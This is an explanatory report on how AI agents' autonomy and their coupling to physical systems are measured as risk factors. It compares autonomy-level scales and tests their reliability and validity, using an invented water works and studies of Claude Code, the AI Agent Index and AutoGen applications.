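# Measuring AI autonomy and integration with physical systems as risk factors

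## What is being measured, and what makes a measure valid

An AI system's autonomy is the extent to which it works without a person's involvement. Its integration with physical systems is the extent to which its outputs move things such as pumps, vehicles, circuit breakers and robot arms. Risk assessments often list both as risk factors, meaning features that make harm more likely or more severe when a capable system errs or someone misuses it. Neither can be measured directly, so people track them with indicators, which are observable quantities that stand in for them. Some people sort systems into autonomy levels, others study the crash records of self-driving cars, and the business school IMD combines autonomy and physical reach into one reading of its AI Safety Clock. How far anyone should trust such an indicator depends on what "autonomy" and "integration" mean, and on a few tests that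 social scientists developed for this kind of measure.

### Agents, automation and operational technology

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found developers applying it to everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's products, defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition is practical because tool calls leave records that researchers can count. An agent's tools also determine its action space, the set of actions open to it.

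Automation is an older and wider idea than autonomy. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines it as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, report that many writers distinguish "automatic" machines, which respond mechanically to an input, from "automated" ones, which follow more complex rules, and "autonomous" ones, which have some ability to learn. Many machines fall between these categories, partly because people judge autonomy both by how often a machine needs an operator and by its skill in coping with an uncertain environment and handling the decisions its task involves. Autonomy can also differ between the functions of a single machine. The sentry gun that Firlej and Taeihagh describe finds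 its targets autonomously but does not move or fire autonomously, so a single grade for the whole gun would mislead.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that runs unwatched in the background all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. A limitation of this definition is that the "user" may be another AI agent, so an agent that clears every step with a second agent would count as having little autonomy even if no person were involved.

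An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical change, such as a motor, a valve or a switch. Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers around such devices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes in it programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, from industrial control systems to transport and building automation. This definition covers monitoring as well as control, so an agent that reads pressure gauges is connected to operational technology even if it can't move anything. Simply counting connected systems would group it with an agent that opens valves. It is more useful to consider physical coupling, which is how directly, how fast and with how much effect a system's outputs change the physical world.

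### An invented water works

An invented example helps to keep these terms apart. The plant does not exist and all its figures are made up.

A small water works runs an AI agent that reads 30 sensors and sets the speed of a pump and the opening of a valve. The pump and valve have four settings each, which gives 16 combinations. The agent makes 200 tool calls a day, of which 120 read sensors, 50 are analyses and 30 are writes, or calls that change a setting. Six writes a day, one every four hours, go to an operator, who takes ten minutes to review each one. The other 24 take effect without approval. A wrong setting overflows a tank in 40 minutes. A hard-wired float switch, which works without software, blocks the worst settings.

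### Capability, permission and practice

People use "autonomy" for three facts about an agent. Capability for autonomy is what the agent could complete without help if allowed. Granted autonomy is what its design, settings and permissions let it do without asking. Exercised autonomy is what it does in use without a person's involvement.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work, separates what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers give each system a capability level from C1 to C5, which caps its allowed level. They then choose that allowed level, from A1 to A5, according to the risk, the reversibility of the actions and the organisation's readiness to answer for them. One deployed system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair from a stated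 goal (C4), but it runs under supervision (A3) because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. A second system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks at C3, but the company limits it to giving advice (A2) because equipment of the wrong size cannot be taken back once it is down the well. Two systems in one company are too few to generalise from, but they show that an agent's permissions cannot be inferred from its capability score. Feng and colleagues likewise argue, from the design side, that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

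Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the product best documented in all three senses of capability, permissions and practice. The capability figure in early 2026 was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Permissions were more restrictive. By default the user had to approve every action, though Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. In practice, the median turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was only about 42 minutes.

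METR's five hours and Anthropic's 42 minutes measure different things, as Anthropic itself points out, so the difference between them is not a measure of unused autonomy. The five hours is the time a person would need for the task, while the 42 minutes is the clock time of a turn by a machine that may work much faster. METR's tests also run with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. Anthropic does conclude that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than they exercise. Its second piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly over several months instead of jumping with each new model. This is decent evidence that something besides capability was driving the growth, but it does not show how large the overhang is, and it comes from a single product used mostly for programming.

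Granted and exercised autonomy can also diverge without anyone changing a setting. Suppose the operator at the water works starts approving all six writes without looking at them. The permissions haven't changed and the log still shows six approvals a day, but the agent is now in effect running the plant alone. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation making a similar point about weapons, that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises little if any judgment.

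### Why autonomy and physical reach count as risk factors

Greater autonomy can increase risk because people have fewer chances to catch an agent's errors. A person who sees each step can stop a mistake before it becomes the input to the next one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats this trade-off as unavoidable, since an agent gains autonomy only when outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker.

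Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case that developers should not build fully autonomous agents and that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They sort systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls, from none up to "fully autonomous" agents that write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They then examine how giving the system more control affects each of fourteen values, such as privacy, security and safety. Safety worries them most. Steps that look harmless individually can combine into something harmful, and guardrails cover only what people foresaw, while an agent that writes new code can keep creating processes outside them. They cite a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the error by comparing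 separate warning systems.

This is a reasoned argument. Mitchell and colleagues identified benefits and risks from research papers, industry surveys, product descriptions and news reports, and they give no accident rates for agents at different levels of autonomy. The missile alarm shows that a human check can be very valuable when there is time to make it, but it doesn't show that risk rises with every step up in autonomy.

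Physical reach matters for a different reason. Its errors can injure people or damage equipment, and they are often hard to undo. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that generates and executes control commands for a chemical process, which can't be reversed, with one that commits changes to a code repository, where someone can restore the earlier version. Physical errors can also cause damage quickly, before a person's next check. At the water works, a bad write just after one of the operator's approvals will flood the tank more than three hours before the next approval is due, unless the float switch stops it.

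Autonomy and integration with physical systems need not go together. Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents for risk and for autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and only 2.9 for autonomy. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Some of these actions may have been simulated, and Anthropic offers the scores only for comparing actions with one another. Still, they fit the common-sense view that autonomy is more dangerous the more the agent can affect.

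The objection to all this is that people are sometimes the weaker part of the system. They can be too slow or careless, and some work is too dangerous for them. The FAA standard keeps the user in command because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. It says that automation should not veto a user's action unless the user can override the veto, but it makes an exception when the user has no time to decide. Mitchell and colleagues grant that robots may save lives by defusing bombs or working in hazardous plants, and they record the opposing view that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. Firlej and Taeihagh contrast the US Department of Defense, which in 2012 required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, with the Department of Transportation, whose later guidance on self-driving vehicles no longer assumed a human driver. Anthropic,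 which sells agents and so has an interest in the question, argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

The float switch at the water works acts without human approval, and it is probably the safest thing in the building. Unlike the agent, it does only one thing, and everyone knows what that is. The disagreement about autonomy is largely about how close an AI agent can come to that predictability, and whether a person would do any better in the minutes available. Knowing only how autonomous a system is does not answer either question.

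### The tests of a measure

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe, such as intelligence or social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied their methods to computing, using "construct" for the abstract property and "operationalisation" for the procedure that turns it into numbers. In the simplest model, a measured value equals the true value plus an error. Averaging many measurements removes random errors, but not errors that lean one way. Their example of the latter is self-reported height on dating sites, which men exaggerate more often than women do, and by more.

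Reliability comes first: does the same thing, measured again, get the same result? Jacobs and Wallach recall a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. His teaching had hardly changed that much. For autonomy the commoner worry is whether two reviewers of the same agent give it the same grade. The raw percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people who both pick the most popular grade most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

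κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers label agents "supervised" or "unsupervised", and each chooses "supervised" for about 82% of them. They would agree about 70% of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the reviewers actually agree on 80% of the agents, kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33, which is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

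A reliable measure can still be consistently wrong. The remaining tests concern validity, the degree to which a measure captures the right thing. The most basic is content coverage. COMPAS, a scoring tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts new arrests, which leave out unsolved crimes and include people who did nothing. A measure of autonomy that counted only approvals would have a similar gap. At the water works, it would record six approvals a day but miss the 24 other writes and the speed at which a tank fills.

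A measure should also agree with other measures of the same property. Agreement is weak evidence if both share a flaw, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that a second tool built on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS for this reason. Disagreement can also be informative. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, which suggests more autonomy, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests less. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. If so, neither number on its own measures how much people oversee the agent.

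Separation is the converse requirement, that a measure should not track some other property by accident. One model in American health care used patients' expected costs as a proxy for their need for care. Only 18% of the patients it selected for extra help were Black, because Black patients had received less care, and so had lower costs, than white patients with comparable needs. The model was therefore partly measuring access to care. Measures of autonomy are most likely to track capability by accident. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy. Some correlation is legitimate, since people will not leave an agent unsupervised for long if it fails at every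 task. But if an "autonomy" score rises whenever a better model is installed, while permissions and supervision stay the same, the score is measuring capability.

The last test of validity is prediction, which matters most for a risk factor. Agents that score higher on autonomy or physical coupling should, other things being equal, go on to cause more or worse harm. Checking this requires records of both harm and use, which are scarce outside a few fields such as self-driving cars.

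Jacobs and Wallach treat validity on all these tests as a matter of degree that has to be argued for with evidence, which AI research often lacks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered any evidence of validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' own judgments were not very consistent either. On 46 papers that two people coded independently, agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a variant that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. The choice of variant matters, because the two reviewers of agents above would score 0.60 on this formula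 instead of 0.33.

The same questions arise when the reviewer is a machine. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to language models that judge other systems' output, and much of the data on agents in use now comes from models in that role. When Anthropic checked by hand how well Claude recognised human involvement in tool calls, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude therefore overcounts human involvement, so its estimate that 73% of tool calls have a human in the loop in some way is best read as an upper bound, and a larger sample would not correct this error.

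## Scales of autonomy levels and their difficulties

The most common way to measure autonomy is to place a system on a numbered scale that runs from full human control to none. A reviewer reads the description of each level and picks the one that fits best. This requires no experiments or special data, and the result is easy to write into a contract or a law. Engineers have produced such scales since the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted several of them to AI agents. But the scales measure different things, and many systems fit more than one level of the same scale.

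### Scales for machines and vehicles

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces a later summary of its ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers the person a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person at level 7, does so only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

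The scale therefore mixes who decides with who is told. A machine that acts alone and reports everything sits three levels below one that acts alone and reports nothing, although people have equally little say over both beforehand.

A single level also fits badly when a machine does several jobs, as the sentry gun does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a separate grade for each of four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

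For cars, the usual scale is standard J3016 from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its six levels depend on who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and under what conditions. At level 0 the person does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with one function, such as steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both, but the driver must keep watching. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs no driver within certain areas and weather, and a level 5 car can go anywhere a human driver could. Level 4 cars can differ greatly, since one may be limited to a few streets in dry weather and another may cover a whole city.

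NIST's framework for unmanned vehicles, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), goes further in accounting for operating conditions. It has three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and independence from people. *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) calls the third axis "human interface". Because the axes are separate, ALFUS can show that a robot mowing an empty field unaided is more independent than one searching a collapsed building with occasional advice, and also that the second robot has a more complex mission in a more difficult environment.

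Bae and colleagues grade teams of vehicles on five functions: splitting a mission into tasks, matching tasks to vehicles' abilities, allocating the tasks, putting them in order and dealing with new ones. Each function gets a 1 if a person is in the loop, a 2 if a person monitors and a 3 if nobody is involved. In their example, a pilot does the splitting and matching, the vehicles allocate tasks among themselves by auction and order them, and the pilot monitors any reallocation. The team's grade is A1-B1-C3-D3-E2, one of 243 possible combinations. This is much more informative than a single number, but it no longer gives a ranking, so there is no way to tell from the grades whether this team is more or less autonomous than one graded 2 on everything.

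Some scales presented as measures of autonomy actually grade capability. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a scale for drones that runs from 0 to 9. A drone is rated higher as it becomes able to follow a planned route, switch between plans, cope with faults and, from level 6, coordinate with other drones.

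Atyabi and colleagues also tried three older measures on three hypothetical underwater vehicles, one controlled entirely by an operator, one partly autonomous and one fully autonomous. All three had to travel between the same points through strong currents and obstacles. A measure from the Draper Laboratory gave them identical scores, because it is based on what a vehicle can accomplish, regardless of whether software or a person does the thinking. A vehicle with a good radio link to a skilled operator therefore scores as well as one that works alone. A second measure, based on a robot's ability to move, gather energy and protect itself, did separate the three vehicles, but only under ideal conditions, such as a constant and reliable link for the operator. Atyabi and colleagues concluded that the measures are open to interpretation. Because the vehicles were hypothetical and one team did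 all the grading, this is a demonstration and not a study of reliability, but the Draper measure clearly failed the separation test.

### Scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role the design leaves to the user. To show that this role is a design choice, they keep the model, its tools and the user's request the same and vary only how the agent involves the user. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

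At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and carries out the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and works for long stretches and asks for direction, and the user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, for instance at a login page, or needs approval for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log but whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

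The same question can fall at different levels depending on how the agent phrases it. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent might pick a format and ask the user to approve it.

An agent's autonomy level depends on its tools and setting as well as its model, so Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which a given agent may run in a given environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues would check the level by measuring how much help the agent asks for during a task. Other researchers have suggested scoring the agent's code instead.

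Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite view in 2023. Their levels describe the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally "agent", which for them means fully autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* reports that, in their scheme, higher levels of autonomy become possible as systems become more capable. They also pair levels with risks. Using AI as a tool risks over-reliance, for example when people lose their own writing skills. AI as a consultant risks targeted manipulation, as a collaborator emotional attachment to artificial companions, and as an expert mass displacement of workers. These risks differ in kind, so a higher level does not simply mean more of the same danger.

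*Defining AI Agents* presents these scales alongside two others. In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to grade how many of its tasks a system can do alone, from one to all of them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has four levels of "action autonomy". At the lowest level, the system only recommends actions. At the second, it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement.

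The scales use the same terms for different roles. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. In Feng and colleagues' scale, these terms describe the user, who is a "collaborator" at level 2 and a "consultant" at level 3. A supplier who advertises a "consultant-level agent" could therefore mean a program that responds only when prompted, or one that works for hours and occasionally asks the user for advice.

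The top levels don't match either. Feng and colleagues give the user of a level 5 agent an off-switch, but a system that acts until someone stops it belongs one level below the top under the OECD's wording.

More seriously, the scales differ on whether an agent's permissions affect its level. Suppose a company requires an agent that can do all its work alone to ask before every step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what a system can do, so the agent's level on their scale should stay the same, but it drops sharply on the scale of Feng and colleagues. In the terms used earlier, the first scale measures capability for autonomy and the second measures granted autonomy. Neither measures exercised autonomy, which can be determined only from records of use.

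Converting between scales therefore requires judgement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, treats level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 is a system that does most tasks alone and turns to people for critical decisions, which could equally describe Feng and colleagues' level 4, where the user is an approver.

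### Grading the water works

The invented water works shows how much an agent's autonomy level depends on the choice of scale. Its agent makes 30 changes a day to the pump and valve, and an operator approves six of them. The control-room screen also displays every change after the agent has made it, while sensor readings and analyses go into a log that the operator can open.

| Scale | What it grades | The water-works agent |
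|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, levels 1 to 10 | Who decides and who is told | 5 for the six approved changes, 7 for the other 24 |
| Feng and colleagues, levels 1 to 5 | The user's role | 4, with the operator as approver |
| OECD, four levels | Whether a person must approve an action or can stop it | Second level for the six, third or fourth for the 24 |

All of these grades are open to dispute. Level 4 is the best fit on the scale of Feng and colleagues, but their level 4 agents ask for approval when a step is consequential, while this one asks on a fixed four-hour schedule. If the operator can also take over the pump by hand, the plant has a feature of level 2. The OECD grade depends on whether anyone is watching the screen during the 40 minutes that a tank takes to overflow, so it could differ between the day and night shifts even if the agent stays the same.

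Applying Sheridan and Verplank's levels separately to each function that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish gives a better picture. The agent is at level 8 for reading sensors and analysing the results, because the operator learns of these steps only by opening the log. For deciding, it is at level 5 when the change needs approval and level 7 when it doesn't. For acting, it is always at level 7, because it moves the pump or valve itself, even when a person has approved the setting, and the screen then reports the action. Most of its 200 daily calls are at level 8, which has the least human involvement of the three, but those calls only read and analyse. The calls that could flood a tank are at levels 5 and 7.

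Another difficulty is that a scale that grades only human involvement will always put simple safety devices alongside agents with the most ambitious tasks. The float switch is safe, but it belongs at level 10, the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because nobody can overrule it and it reports to nobody. ALFUS separates the two better, since the switch would score high for independence and close to zero for mission complexity. Anyone using a scale of human involvement to measure risk therefore needs a second measure, of the task the machine is meant to do.

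### Why averages of levels mislead

Averaging an agent's grades can misrepresent how it operates. At the water works, 24 changes at level 7 and six at level 5 average 6.6, which falls between levels 6 and 7. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 6 means that a person has a limited time to veto the action, and no change at the plant works like that.

The underlying problem is that autonomy levels are ordinal. Their numbers give an order but don't measure the distances between levels, whereas an average treats every step as the same size. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that going from collaborator to consultant adds as much autonomy as going from approver to observer.

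Averaging autonomy levels is an error that can reverse a comparison, because the result depends on how the levels are numbered. Company A has three agents, all at level 3. Company B has two at level 2 and one at level 4. The averages are 3 and about 2.7, so A's agents seem more autonomous. If the five levels are renumbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, on the view that the upper steps are larger, A's average is still 3 but B's rises to about 3.3. B's agents now seem more autonomous, although the agents and the order of the levels are unchanged.

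Adding up the levels also hides differences between systems. The team of vehicles that Bae and colleagues graded A1-B1-C3-D3-E2 has a total of 10, the same as a team graded 2 for every function, although a person makes the first two decisions in the first team and only monitors them in the second.

Counts and medians are safer than averages. Company A's median agent is at level 3 and B's at level 2 under either numbering, and a count such as "one agent in three is at level 4 or above" also stays true if the levels are renumbered. People in other fields do average ordinal grades, which can work if the steps between grades are roughly equal, but there is good reason to doubt that the steps between autonomy levels are. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that fails alone but succeeds once its user clicks to approve. They judge the risks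 to be similar, which makes the step between levels 4 and 5 small in that case. The same step could be very large if the user reads each request carefully and refuses the bad ones.

### The case for abandoning levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many studies of levels that the department had paid for, and found them of little use to people designing unmanned systems.

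The task force objected that levels imply distinct steps where there is a continuum, from a person making every decision to a computer handling many functions under loose supervision. It also objected that levels suggest a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. In practice, some functions need a person while others run without one, so a system can be at several levels at once, and the division of work changes between phases of a mission. Most importantly, the task force thought that levels draw attention to the machine when what matters is how the machine and its operators work together. Designers who aimed for higher levels had added separate functions without making the whole system better at coping with surprises.

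The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework. Designers would record which decisions the computer makes and which the person makes, for each role from vehicle operator to mission commander and for each phase of the mission. They would also record the trade-offs they had made. For instance, software that finds the best answer in familiar situations may be more likely to fail in unfamiliar ones.

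This advice was about design, not about whether levels predict accidents. The task force thought that the department was using too little autonomy. Its objections do not apply equally to every scale. The complaint about neglecting people has little force against the scale by Feng and colleagues, which defines levels by what the user does. But the objection that levels vary within a mission applies to every scale, as the water works example shows. This variation makes grades less reliable, because two reviewers who have different moments in mind will give different grades.

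Shneiderman similarly criticizes one-dimensional scales for assuming that more automation means less human control. He proposes measuring the two on separate axes. A modern camera is highly automated and still does what the photographer wants, so it scores high on both. An airbag is highly automated and gives its user no control, which is appropriate because it must act in a fraction of a second. A piano gives its player a great deal of control and has almost no automation. As a warning, he cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail. They left the system out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it.

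He also reports that Sheridan was surprised, in 2000, at how seriously people had taken the published levels. But Shneiderman offers no procedure for placing a system on either of his axes, so his framework is better as a corrective to the scales than as a replacement for them. The task force's framework is more detailed but has a similar drawback. It describes each system, which is useful to an engineer but awkward for a regulator who wants to count the systems above some threshold.

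### Levels and legal responsibility

The best argument for keeping levels is probably that courts and insurers need definite thresholds. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the European think tank interface, looks to British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an injury while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, which may be the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with criminal responsibility. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The company behind the system is responsible for offences such as speeding or running a red light. If the vehicle has no user-in-charge, the company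 is responsible for any driving offence.

Soder and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents based on the same principle, that responsibility should follow control. Users would carry most of the liability for agents at the low levels, because they can see and direct what those agents do. Liability would shift to developers as users lose that ability. For level 5, they suggest that strict liability may be appropriate, meaning a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. They expect this scheme to reward developers for building in approvals, logs and emergency controls, since an agent with more of these would be classed at a lower level.

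Responsibility is hard to assign by level, and the brief itself is inconsistent about it. Its summary has responsibility beginning to move to developers at level 3, while its main text leaves level 3 with the user. The brief concedes that nobody has a good way of turning the levels into measurements. It also warns that if less control always meant less liability, people could deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly, believing they would not be held responsible. The evidence from cars was limited too. Britain had no self-driving vehicles on its roads when the brief was written, and the 2024 Act relies on official authorisation of each vehicle, which has no equivalent for AI agents.

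The British rules are perhaps a weaker precedent for levels than the brief suggests. The outcome of a case depends on who was in control at the moment of the offence, which can change several times during one journey. The law therefore does not need to give the car a single grade for the whole trip, and this avoids the Defense Science Board's objection. Deciding who was in control is also much simpler than deciding where a system sits on a five-point scale. If a tank overflowed at the water works, a court would want to know whether the operator had approved that particular change, and the agent's "level 4" rating would hardly help.

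### Gradings of real products

The 2025 AI Agent Index applied the levels of Feng and colleagues to products on the market. Kevin Feng is an author of both works, but he and most of his Index co-authors do not work for the companies whose products they graded. The Index's website places chat-based agents at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. It places agents that automate office work in companies at levels 1 and 2 while someone is designing the workflow, and at levels 3 to 5 once the workflow is running.

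The split for office agents supports the Defense Science Board's position, since the same product moves up the scale when its designer is no longer involved. Even for running agents, the range is very wide, from agents that regularly ask for advice to agents that nobody can redirect. The Index also reports that autonomy levels are rising as new products appear, but only five of its 30 products are browser agents, so a few launches of that type could account for much of the trend.

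Staufer and colleagues took their information from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not run experiments on the agents. Where a product could be set up in several ways, they graded the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. This rule is sensible because it gives every reviewer the same version to grade, but the results show the most autonomy a product permits rather than how much customers actually give it. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

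To be included, an agent had to reach at least level 2, yet the range for chat agents starts at level 1. This is probably because people can use an agent at a lower level than the highest it allows. A product would then need a range of levels, and the requirement would apply only to the top of that range.

The AI Agent Index reports few discrepancies between reviewers, but its figure doesn't show how well they agree on autonomy levels. Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each of 30 products, or 1,350 in all, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 fields, less than 3%, and settled them by discussion. They also used an AI model, GPT-5.2, to look for inaccuracies, and the Index reports that people checked each of its suggestions. The fields include release dates and prices, on which people should seldom differ. If the autonomy level takes up one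 field per product, it accounts for 30 of the 1,350, and the 37 discrepancies could include all of those 30 or none. Reviewing someone else's entry is also an easier test than grading the product afresh, because the reviewer starts from an answer.

One comparison suggests that grades may vary. In their original essay, Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a web browser for its user, at level 2. The Index puts its browser agents at levels 4 and 5. These are later and different products, so both gradings may be right, but the gap is large enough to justify a check in which two people separately grade the same products from the same documents and someone then calculates kappa for the levels alone. A disagreement between levels 1 and 5 should presumably count for more than one between levels 4 and 5, but deciding how much more requires assigning distances between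 the levels, which the scale does not define.

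## Scoring an agent's code, permissions and tools

An agent's code, permission settings and list of tools are more exact than the descriptions usually used to grade it by level, which leave out a good deal. They determine much of what the agent can do and when it has to ask for approval. A reviewer can examine them without running the agent, so the method is inexpensive and safe to use on an agent that isn't yet trusted. It measures granted autonomy and the action space, but not what the agent goes on to do.

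### Reading the orchestration code

An AI agent's orchestration code is the ordinary software that feeds the language model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and determines when the agent stops. Many developers build it with a ready-made framework. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) graded the orchestration code of ten applications that use AutoGen, a free framework from Microsoft. Three of the paper's five authors worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub.

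Each application received a grade on five attributes. Two of them, actions and environment, describe the impact the application could have, and the other three describe how well people can oversee it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Composio's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code | Higher |
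| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer | Higher |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit | Lower |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | Higher |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Lower |

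Reviewers assign most of these grades by looking up settings. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has the values "always", "terminate" and "never", which match the three grades. For orchestration, a limit of one round gets the lowest grade, a larger limit gets the middle grade, and no limit gets the highest. For actions, an application gets the highest grade unless its developer has explicitly turned code execution off. This rule is strict because an agent that can run code can do anything software can do, including operate physical actuators.

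The last column of the table gives the grades for Composio, a platform on which people build their own agents. Composio gets the highest grade for actions because its agents can run code. AutoGen normally runs this code inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, but Composio's developers consistently overrode this default. The agents also never wait for human input, but they follow a fixed sequence of steps and the user can see what they are doing. Cihon and colleagues do not combine the five grades into one score, which avoids the problems of averaging levels.

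Three researchers scored the applications and agreed on final grades. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), and lowest for observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). The figure for actions is low partly because the applications were so similar. Eight of the ten received the highest grade and two the middle one, so raters who gave out grades in those proportions would agree 68% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.30 would then correspond to actual agreement of about 78%. Actions were also hard to grade because developers can add custom tools or further frameworks that don't appear in AutoGen's own settings.

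Some of the final grades seem inconsistent with the scoring rule. Two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama, each have one sub-agent that consults a person and others that do not. The rule gives such applications the middle grade for human involvement, but Dream Team received the highest grade and GraphRAG_Ollama the lowest.

Cihon and colleagues did not compare any of the grades with the behaviour of running agents, so their study tests the grades' reliability on a small sample but not their validity. They caution that an agent set to "always" consult a person may still continue after a delay if its developer has also set up an automatic reply. They also note that in other applications, one agent talks to the user while many sub-agents work out of sight, so a reviewer who sees that the code includes a human may overestimate how much that person sees.

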